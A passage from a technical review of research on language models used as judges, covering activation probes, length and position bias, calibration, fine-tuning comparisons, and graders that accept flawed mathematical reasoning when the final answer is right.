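Probes trained on these remainders did worse but stayed above chance. The residual-stream probe fell from 0.846 to 0.686, against 0.507 with shuffled labels, and the lens probe fell from 0.758 to 0.610, against 0.500. The remaining signal was above its shuffled control for all 50 judges. On the four benchmarks where the researchers compared removing length alone with removing all nine features, the results differed by less than 0.005, so length was the feature that mattered.

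Much of the probe's original lead therefore came from length. Some of the remaining lead may too, because the subtraction removes only the part of an input that grows in proportion to length. Suppose one input is +1 when answer A is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and four pairs have length differences of −10, −1, 1 and 10 words. The best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.11, and subtracting it leaves 0.09, −0.89, 0.89 and −0.09. If we compare each pair where A is longer with each pair where A is shorter, the remainder is still higher for the pair where A is longer in three of the four comparisons.

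*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes could still recover small traces of surface features after linear removal in seven of 13 tasks. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) found a worse case on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where linear removal made a surface-based decision easier for a nonlinear probe to recover, raising the probe's score from 0.581 to 0.827.

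A second control avoids the subtraction by using a subset of LLMBar balanced for length. On this subset, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482. The two controls make it unlikely that length alone explains the results.

Neither control rules out cues that the nine features miss. In the largest adversarial group (134 pairs), Zeng and colleagues had a weak model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, answer the actual instruction. The competing answer was written for a similar instruction, usually by a stronger model or a person. The better answer may therefore be recognizable by its plainer or clumsier prose. The filter makes this worse by keeping pairs on which ChatGPT judges mostly chose wrongly. A probe could do well by detecting which answer a typical chatbot would prefer and choosing the other. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this, because it breaks the link between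 the labels and every cue, good or bad. A better test would apply the probe to new pairs in which polish and correctness vary independently.

### Where the probe helps

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison with all 50 judges on eight benchmarks, which include votes on chatbot answers (MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena), technical questions (JudgeBench) and comparisons of safety or helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF). The table gives average agreement with each benchmark's labels.

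| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, order-averaged | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
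| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

The lens probe beat the single-order verdict on every benchmark, by 0.117 on average. Averaging the verdict over answer orders, which needs no labels or access to activations, accounts for 0.048 of that lead. Outside RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, the lens probe's average lead over the order-averaged verdict is only about 0.015.

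The surface-confound score is the accuracy, on held-out pairs, of a classifier that predicts the label from the lengths of the answers alone, so 0.5 means that length carries no information. Across the eight benchmarks, the score's rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over the single-order verdict was 0.90. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark was left out, and it did not simply reflect the judges' accuracy. Over all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, the gain was about 0.05 larger for each 0.1 increase in the score. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run (0.95), but both runs used the same eight benchmarks, so the relationship still needs to be tested on new ones.

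The rule of thumb is to use a probe when the score is at least 0.75. Any cut-off between 0.62 and 0.77 would have sorted the eight benchmarks the same way, because none scored in that range. The lens probe's lead over order-averaging also doesn't change abruptly across the range. It is 0.042 on MT-Bench, just below the range, and 0.053 on easy RewardBench, just above it.

The correlation may also arise because anything trained on labels that length predicts can do well by learning length. A length-only classifier's gain over the single-order verdict (the surface-confound score minus the verdict's accuracy) is 0.34 on RewardBench 2, 0.32 on LLMBar and 0.08 on easy RewardBench, but about -0.06 on HH-RLHF. This is much the same pattern, and it involves no hidden judgment. On RewardBench 2, length alone (0.96) beat the residual-stream probe (0.907), and the signal left after removing the nine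 features was only 0.086 above the shuffled control. The score is therefore a good guide to where training on local labels helps, but a weaker guide to where a judge's activations hold a correct preference that its verdict doesn't reflect.

The labels in *RewardBench 2* are also not ordinary human votes. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked instructions with programs, and for mathematics they took majority votes and then verified them by hand. For factual questions, they kept an answer only when two language models agreed about its accuracy, so some of the labels are AI verdicts.

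### New benchmarks, new judges and single answers

Probes trained on one benchmark did badly on others. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on seven of their eight benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, it beat the judge's stated verdict in only one of the eight cases. A probe trained on LLMBar and tested on RewardBench 2 lost 0.29. If that loss is relative to the verdict, as seems likely, the probe was right well under half the time, so whatever it had learned on LLMBar tended to favor the worse answer on RewardBench 2. A learned preference for short answers or plain prose could easily cause this, but a correct judgment of quality should not. A more elaborate version, pooled over datasets, gained 0.03 on benchmarks it was not trained on.

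Transfer between judges was only slightly better. The researchers trained a probe on the lens readings of 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth without any labels for that judge. On LLMBar, the probe beat the new judge's verdict by 0.077 on average and for 78% of judges, but it was still not much better than guessing. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, it was worse than the verdict by 0.007 and 0.031. Adding length raised the gain on LLMBar to 0.322, but Mukherjee and Sitaram discount that figure because length nearly determines the labels there.

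It seems easier to predict what a judge will do than which answer people prefer. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict would change if the answers swapped places. Such probes need no human labels, since running the judge in both orders shows whether the verdict changes. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, their AUC ranged from 0.621 to 0.850 across four small judges. This was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than that of a classifier given the judge's stated confidence, its logit margin, its choice and the answer lengths. Without retraining, the probes reached 0.685 to 0.853 on MT-Bench. An overseer could use them to decide which pairs are worth judging a second time, since the first verdict was right on only 47–51% of the pairs whose verdict flipped, compared with 60–69% of the others.

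Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested the account on single-answer scoring. They predicted that reading the activations would bring no advantage there, because there is no second answer to differ in length or position. They used Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of answers in Indian languages that people had scored against a rubric. On Samiksha, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for a probe. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the judges' own scores and −0.053 for a probe.

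The prediction held, but the test was weak. Neither the judges' scores nor the readings from their best layers were related to the human scores. That result fits judges that never computed the relevant judgment at least as well as it fits judges whose scores already reflect what they computed. Each test also had only 80 scored answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did improve single-answer scores by combining several layers.

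### Changing verdicts from inside

To find where in the network a verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on pairs of answers in both orders and patched activations from one run into the other. They tried ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the earliest depth at which the patch changed the verdict on most pairs. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network, around layer 23 in a 40-layer model. The logit lens, which applies the model's final weights to earlier activations, first gave the final verdict at 0.91, around layer 36. Patching worked earlier than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. With so few depths and pairs the exact positions are rough, but the order is fairly clear. By the middle layers the activations can already determine the verdict, although the lens can't yet decode it.

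These depths are for the verdict the judge gives, whether or not it is correct. On adversarial pairs, the untrained lens was wrong at every depth, and averaging all layers gave an accuracy of only 0.461. So there was no readable right answer in the middle layers that disappeared near the end. The right answer could be read only after a probe learned from human labels how to weight the readings.

Position bias has a more definite location in the model. It persists in some fairly recent judges, although the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had almost none. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when two summaries were swapped, GPT-OSS-120b still chose the same position in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the attention heads responsible, the parts of a layer that carry information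 from one token to another. Switching off the most important heads cut position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark cut the bias on others by 51%, so this repair transferred much better than the probes did.

Finding the heads requires switching them off. A common shortcut estimates a component's importance from what it adds directly to the output scores, but these estimates correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects of removal. The shortcut misses the roughly 82% of the biased effect that passed through other components before reaching the output. Even a head that passes a removal test may serve another function. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined heads that earlier methods had linked to social bias and found that a ranking based only on response length was nearly the reverse of the bias ranking,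 with a correlation of −0.95 in one model and −0.77 in another.

For length, the researchers found a direction u in the activations, scaled to length 1, and removed it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

This changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with human labels did not change. Removing a bias does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate, and an overseer who measured only the bias would wrongly call this repair a success.

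### Probes against prompts, sampling and fine-tuning

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared the lens probe with simpler fixes, using six judges, four benchmarks and 256 labelled pairs. Average accuracy was 0.568 for the plain verdict, 0.581 for the majority of five sampled verdicts, 0.600 for order-averaging, 0.617 for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, and 0.682 for the probe. Repeated sampling can't remove a consistent preference for long answers. The probe's overall lead came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it led by 0.17 to 0.21, and it was slightly behind on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

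The budgets are not fully equal, because sampling and prompting don't use the 256 labels. The length-only classifier does use labels, and it would be hard to beat on RewardBench 2. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a more general method, which corrects a judge's output probabilities for many groups of answers at once, such as those from the judge's own model family. The paper reports better predictions on pairwise benchmarks.

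Stronger prompts can also help a capable judge. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4 to prioritize faithful execution of the instruction, which raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Asking it to also write its own criteria and answer before judging raised accuracy to 82.8%, close to what the residual-stream probe achieved with much smaller models. The first change did not help ChatGPT, whose accuracy went from 32.0% to 30.6%. An overseer with access to a better judge may therefore gain as much by switching to it as by probing a weaker one.

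Retraining the judge is the more demanding comparison. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, in this case 23.6 billion of them. LoRA freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

With a rank of r = 16, as in the study, LoRA trains about 164,000 numbers for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix instead of 26 million. The full fine-tuning test used one 24-billion-parameter judge, 3,349 labels and 590 test pairs. The LoRA test used four judges and 256 labels.

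| Test | Benchmark | Original judge | Lens probe | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | RewardBench 2 | 0.787 | 0.893 | 0.818 |
| Full fine-tuning | JudgeBench | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Full fine-tuning | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.716 | 0.707 | 0.569 |
| Full fine-tuning | All test pairs | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.659 |
| LoRA | LLMBar, adversarial | 0.437 | 0.774 | 0.881 |
| LoRA | JudgeBench | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
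| LoRA | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.667 | 0.592 | 0.753 |
| LoRA | Mean | 0.550 | 0.634 | 0.724 |

The probe beat full fine-tuning by 0.094, but fine-tuning made this judge worse, which suggests a poor training recipe. Mukherjee and Sitaram used untuned default settings, and say that the training mainly taught the judge to answer in the expected format, which it had done in only 0.3% of replies before. They don't claim that probes beat well-tuned training.

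LoRA gives a better indication of what training can do. With the same number of labels, it was more accurate than the probe by 0.090 on average and by 0.107 on LLMBar, where a probe should be most useful. The probe leaves the judge's weights unchanged but can still reduce accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.075 less accurate than the plain verdict. The probe's remaining advantage is its small size. It learns 41 numbers and takes up 164 bytes, while the fully fine-tuned model takes up 94 gigabytes. On this evidence, LoRA looks like the better choice when an overseer can train the judge and has a few hundred suitable labels.

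### Abstaining and labelling training data

If a judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, people can take over the cases where it is least confident. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked pairs by confidence and averaged the accuracy over every share of pairs the judge might decide, from only the most confident to all of them. On LLMBar this average was 0.822 for the probe and 0.431 for the verdict, with the verdict's margin used as its confidence. Verdicts with larger margins there were, if anything, more often wrong. On RewardBench 2 the averages were 0.921 for the probe and 0.744 for the verdict. Much of the difference arises because the probe is more accurate to begin with. On HH-RLHF the probe's average was lower than the verdict's, at 0.592 against 0.622.

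The researchers also used the probe to label training data. They labelled the same answer pairs with a judge's verdicts, its probe and the benchmark's labels, and trained a small model on each version by direct preference optimization. This method makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. They then measured how often each trained model favoured the right answer on held-out pairs.

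| Benchmark | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2 (another judge) | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2 | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

On LLMBar, the judge's verdicts were right only 53% of the time, so the smaller model learned almost nothing useful from training on them. Training on probe labels instead closed about 90% of the gap to training on the benchmark's own labels, but the test had only 80 pairs. On RewardBench 2, the improvements were 0.011 to 0.026, and the last one disappeared when the researchers repeated the run.

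Using probe labels still requires human labels, because the probe was trained on labelled pairs of the same kind. The test pairs also came from the same benchmark, where the shorter answer is usually the right choice. A model trained on labels from the prefer-shorter rule might have scored nearly as well, and would write short answers whether or not they were good. Testing the trained models on pairs where length and quality are unrelated would show whether the probe's labels taught them to judge quality or gave them a new surface bias.

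## Probes in place of verdicts on ordinary rating tasks

On most benchmarks that weren't built to mislead judges, the lens probe of Mukherjee and Sitaram had little or no lead over order-averaging. Results on *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, are more favourable to probes. Its 95 settings cover creative writing, summarization, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge given no examples, though the probes won only 43 of the 95 settings.

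Both figures can be true because an average reflects the size of each win and a count doesn't. If the probes had led by 25 points in 43 settings and trailed by 6 in the other 52, their average lead would also have been 8 points. The actual leads varied widely. On expert-annotated creative writing, the probes reached 96%, while reward models scored 11–15% and preferred the worse text on all 14 dimensions of quality. On specialized texts such as academic reviews and advertising copy, the probes led 85% to 57%.

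Reversing the choices of the reward models that scored 11–15% on pairs would give the right answer 85–89% of the time, and a handful of labelled pairs would be enough to show that the choices need reversing. Most of the 80-point gap therefore comes from getting the direction of the experts' preferences right. The reversal on all 14 dimensions also suggests that a single trait, perhaps polish, separates the better texts from the worse ones, and the probe may rely on the same trait.

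The probes learn the experts' preferences from labelled pairs, which are also needed to choose a layer. The choice of layer alone made a difference of 8 points on average, as much as the probes' lead, and the best layer for one architecture did not suit another. The reward models and the plain GPT-5.4 judge did not have these labelled pairs. A fairer comparison is with a GPT-5.4 judge whose prompt was optimized with DSPy, a tool that searches for better prompts. This judge narrowed the gap on some tasks, but it remained sensitive to answer order and trailed the probes on the hardest creative and specialized texts.

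No method did well where the annotators disagreed. Accuracy peaked at 57% on cross-cultural ratings from PRISM and on judgments of creativity from Chatbot Arena. Predicting the spread of human ratings may make more sense in such cases than predicting a single right answer. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) learns a correction from a frozen judge's activations and rating scores, and applies it at one layer. The corrected ratings came closer to the human spread in several families of judges.

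### Preferences between two texts

Maiya and colleagues read preferences with and without labels. They gave the model two texts and ended the prompt with a statement that Choice 1 was the better, then repeated this with Choice 2. From the activations at the final token of each version, h₁ and h₂, they subtracted that version's average over the dataset, μ₁ or μ₂, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves. The probe works on the difference:

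d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂), p(Choice 1 is better) = sigmoid(w·d)

A supervised probe learns w from human labels. The unsupervised version uses the direction along which d varies most, and needs labels only to determine which end means "better". Both require two runs of the model per pair.

On six datasets of news summaries, short stories and common-sense questions, the unsupervised probes beat order-averaged prompting in every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Using an unsupervised probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger model of the same family. Supervised probes did better than unsupervised ones.

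The next table shows how well probes on Llama 3.1 70B performed on new datasets. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on a balanced set.

| Tested on | Trained on human ratings of summaries (SummEval) | Trained on correct story endings (ROCStories) | No labels (SummEval texts) |
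|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM, news summaries | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| HANNA, short stories | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| MCTACO, common sense about time | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS, causes and order of events | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A probe trained on human ratings of summaries was close to useless on other datasets, but one trained on labels for story endings transferred about as well as a probe trained without labels. The story-ending task has clear right answers that the model already represents (unsupervised probes score 0.98–0.99 on it), so training on those labels probably found the same direction as the unsupervised method. Unsupervised directions from different datasets were also very similar, whereas most of the supervised ones were nearly unrelated.

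That shared direction most likely represents the model's own preference, which probes measure more accurately than prompting does. This would explain why the direction transfers, but it also means that probes would reproduce any bias in the preference itself. Only labels can correct such a bias, and the correction may not hold on other data. There is some evidence that the more accurate measurement also helps against misleading answers. Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on LLMBar's easier pairs, so the probes could not learn from adversarial labels to favor shorter answers. On the adversarial pairs, the probes lost less accuracy than prompting did in all but one group.

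With 5,000 labelled examples, the supervised probes also beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning for Gemma 2 models of every size. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the opposite for LoRA with 256 labels. The difference in label count can't explain this, because extra labels should favour fine-tuning. The datasets, probes and training settings also differed, so it would be unwise to draw a general ranking from either comparison.

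### Scores for single answers

A judge that scores one answer at a time has a different problem, because it uses only part of an already coarse scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score each answer ten times, using random sampling. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score than the other answer in 50.1% of pairs, and gave both the same score in 42.5%.

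The judge's output probabilities can distinguish between answers that receive the same printed score. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 5% probability of scoring 3, 55% of scoring 4 and 40% of scoring 5. For another answer, it assigns 15% to 2, 30% to 3, 45% to 4 and 10% to 5. It prints 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.35 and 3.5. Anyone with access to the output probabilities can compute these averages without a probe or labels.

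Lai and colleagues extend this average to every layer. Their method, LAGER, uses the logit lens at each layer l and keeps only the raw outputs z_l(s) for the possible scores s. It then computes

z(s) = w₀z₀(s) + w₁z₁(s) + … + w_L·z_L(s)

P(s) = exp(z(s)) / (sum of exp(z(s′)) over all scores s′)

final score = sum of s·P(s) over all scores

The weights can be equal, which requires no labels, or tuned on a small set of human scores. Lai and colleagues tuned them once per model and reused them on every benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores on three benchmarks (FLASK, HelpSteer and BiGGen Bench), over prompts with and without written reasoning.

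| Judge | Printed score | Probability-weighted score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |
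| Mean | 0.426 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 0.496 |

The total gain over the printed score is 0.070. About a third of it comes from the output probabilities alone and less than a quarter from tuning, so most of the gain needs no human scores. Earlier layers help because agreement with people peaks at around layers 20 to 30 in 32-layer models, then drops in the final layers.

LAGER's scores were also used to choose the best tenth of a set of training examples. A model trained on those examples had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.65% against GPT-4, compared with 9.42% when the printed scores were used to choose the examples. Choosing the examples with the longest responses gave 11.82%, so selecting by length alone could achieve most of the improvement.

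Girrbach and colleagues compared the probability-weighted score with the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether an answer is good, and with a linear probe, which they trained on preferences from GPT-4. The table shows average results for three judges on a ten-point scale. For pairs, each judge scored the answers separately, and the researchers broke ties at random.

| Judge | Measure | Printed score | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
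|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Accuracy on pairs | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | Correlation with ratings | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | Accuracy on pairs | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | Correlation with ratings | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 7B | Accuracy on pairs | 0.66 | failed | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Prometheus 7B | Correlation with ratings | 0.36 | failed | 0.03 | 0.40 |

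The probe is most useful when the output scores are unusable, as with Prometheus, which doesn't follow the other two prompts, and Qwen, whose probabilities are badly scaled. For Phi-4, the probe only matches the weighted average on pairs and does worse on ratings. It is trained to separate good answers from bad ones, which pushes its outputs towards the extremes and weakens a linear correlation. When Phi-4 ranked answers from 22 models, so that only the order counted, its probe matched a GPT-5 Mini ranking about as well (0.43) as the weighted average did (0.42).

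These probes needed no human labels. Girrbach and colleagues trained a second set by treating answers from stronger models as good and answers from weaker models as bad, and average accuracy on pairs barely changed. Such labels are easy to produce, but a probe trained on them could learn the style of a particular model.

On JudgeBench, the probes for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B reached 0.88–0.90, although neither was trained on it. This is hard to believe without further checks, because Mukherjee and Sitaram's residual-stream probes averaged 0.548 there after training on JudgeBench itself. Different judges and single-answer reading may explain part of the gap, but the higher scores should be tested with a control for surface features before anyone relies on them.

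LAGER's gains can also be reconciled with the null result of Mukherjee and Sitaram on rubric scoring. On LAGER's benchmarks, the judge's printed scores already agreed moderately with human scores, so LAGER could refine an existing judgment, whereas on the rubric tasks the printed scores were unrelated to the human ones. LAGER also stays on the judge's own scale and learns at most one weight per layer, while the rubric probes had to learn what quality looks like from 80 scored answers. With so few answers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so a gain of 0.07 could easily go undetected.

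The two studies also address different errors. Mukherjee and Sitaram's prediction concerned surface cues that sway a judge comparing two answers, while LAGER recovers detail lost in the last layer and in rounding the score to a whole number. That loss occurs whether or not the judge is comparing answers, so the null result provides little evidence about single-answer scoring by a judge that is roughly right but imprecise.

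### One evaluation, several answer formats

A judge's answer can also depend on the required format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Both answers could come from the same middling estimate of similarity, if the model needs a higher estimate to answer "Yes".

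To test for such an estimate, the researchers traced which connections carry a judgment inside five models. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings, then copied values from the first run into the second, one connection at a time. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, copying the values for at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. They repeated the tracing with models answering in category labels, such as yes and no, instead of ratings. Some components, mostly in the middle and late layers, appeared in both formats, and the researchers call these the Latent Evaluator. Other components, often attention heads near the end of the model, appeared in only one format.

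Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the five models, on all but one test, it damaged general knowledge less than switching off the same number of random components did, so the shared components seem fairly specific to judging.

A stricter test copied the shared components' activations from a prompt with a five-star answer into one whose answer would have been negative. If those activations carry the judgment, the answer should turn positive. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did.

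| Model | Sentence similarity | Entailment | Answer preference | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 4.0 | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not measured | 4.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.0 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.8 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The account fits Qwen2.5 7B very well, but most transfers failed in the other models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific components, partly because steering a single direction in the shared components still changed the output. They acknowledge that the shared activations might also depend on the format in those cases, which would weaken the idea of one common evaluation.

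The single direction can also serve as a score without human labels. On most tasks, its rank correlation with the ratings came within a few points of a supervised probe's. On small preference datasets, it did about as well as the probe and beat the printed answer in four of five models. On Yelp reviews, where a 1-to-5 scale matches the stars people gave, the probability-weighted score was still better. An overseer may therefore get much of the benefit by choosing a format that suits the task and reading the output probabilities.

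### Estimating whether a verdict is right

A probe can also leave the verdict alone and estimate how far to trust it. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, studied judges that write out their reasoning before they choose between two answers. Their probe reads the activations at the last token and predicts the probability p that the verdict is right. Training minimizes the Brier score,

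Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The labels came from a collection of about 23,000 answer pairs, some with human preferences and some with checkable answers.

The table compares the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within bands of similar confidence. The probes were not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

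| Judge | Test set | Stated confidence | Ten sampled verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Checkable answers, same collection | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Checkable answers, same collection | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

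The probe uses about a tenth as much compute as sampling ten verdicts, and it was better calibrated on the first two test sets. On RewardBench, the probe was underconfident, while the judges' usual high confidence was about right because they make fewer mistakes there.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a probe can find a judge's errors. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a probe that outputs 0.7 for every verdict is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which verdicts to check. Radharapu and colleagues' probes did better. The verdicts they rated most highly were more accurate than those the judge was most confident about, though there were fewer of them. But the probes were trained on labels, which the other two methods didn't use. The judge also stated its confidence before the probe read its activations, so the probe could draw on that too. Rescaling the stated confidence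 with the same labels would show how much the activations add.

Repeated verdicts can also agree despite position bias. When Shaik and colleagues gave four small judges 100 pairs of answers a second time in the same order, no verdict changed. But reversing the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge.

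## Graders that accept flawed mathematics when the answer is right

A probe can correct a verdict only if the judge's activations encode a more accurate judgment than the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that this was true of many judges misled by length. It is often not true for mathematics solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Many models accept these solutions, and for some kinds of flaw their activations seem to contain the same mistake.

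Models also produce such solutions on their own. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies examples of these from a small Qwen3 model. In one type, the model wrongly finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still right. Lukassen and colleagues used a catalogue of judge biases that lists overlooking such errors as "fallacy oversight".

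### Four kinds of flaw

Sun and colleagues started from problems with sound solutions and damaged them in one of four ways:

- **Missing premises:** they deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution relies on information that appears nowhere.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** they put the steps in random order, so some steps use results that come later.
- **Missing reasoning:** they deleted an essential step.
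- **Circular reasoning:** a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it.

This gave 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers, all of which the researchers checked by hand. They also built two control sets of 861 solutions each, one of sound solutions with right answers and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. A judge that only solves the problem and compares answers would do well on both control sets but would accept the flawed solutions with right answers.

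In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. In the circular solution, the student claims that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" fixes the number of trucks at 20, and that any other number would make this a different collection. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that the student never wrote. The example isn't entirely clear-cut, because the student does note that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which at least checks the answer.

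### How models and people graded them

Nine frontier models graded each solution from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as right if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and correctly graded at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and 97.4% of the wrong-answer solutions. Accuracy was lower on flawed solutions with right answers, at 25.2% for o1, the oldest model, 51.6% for GPT 5, 78.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the best. The models caught most circular solutions, but many models accepted shuffled ones, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

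Some of the grading errors on solutions with missing steps may reflect lenient marking. In one solution, Henry has 40 miles of a bike trip left after his first stop, and the next line says that he rode 25 miles between his two stops. The solution omits the step of subtracting the 15 miles that remain after the second stop. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but gave full marks anyway, as some teachers would. The instructions listed logical leaps as errors, but none of the six worked examples showed a low grade for a skipped step. One showed a low grade for shuffled steps, and another for a missing premise.

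The researchers also gave the task to 195 adults in the United States, who solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The gap between these rates is 6.3 points, compared with at least 43 for GPT 5. Like the models, people were close to chance when a step was missing. The comparison somewhat favors people because their problems all came from GSM8K, while the models' average includes harder ones. People also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%, so part of their success came from stricter marking.

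Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, had the same weakness. The best of those tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels cause this, though they did not test the explanation. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and recording the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If a strong model repairs a gap in 14 of 16 continuations, the flawed step gets a score of 0.875.

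Answer confirmation bias is a judge's tendency to accept reasoning more readily when it leads to a right answer. The judges' written reasoning fits this pattern. They often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made up an excuse for it. But written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes, and the AI that classified the reasoning agreed with a human annotator in only about three quarters of cases.

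### Two probes

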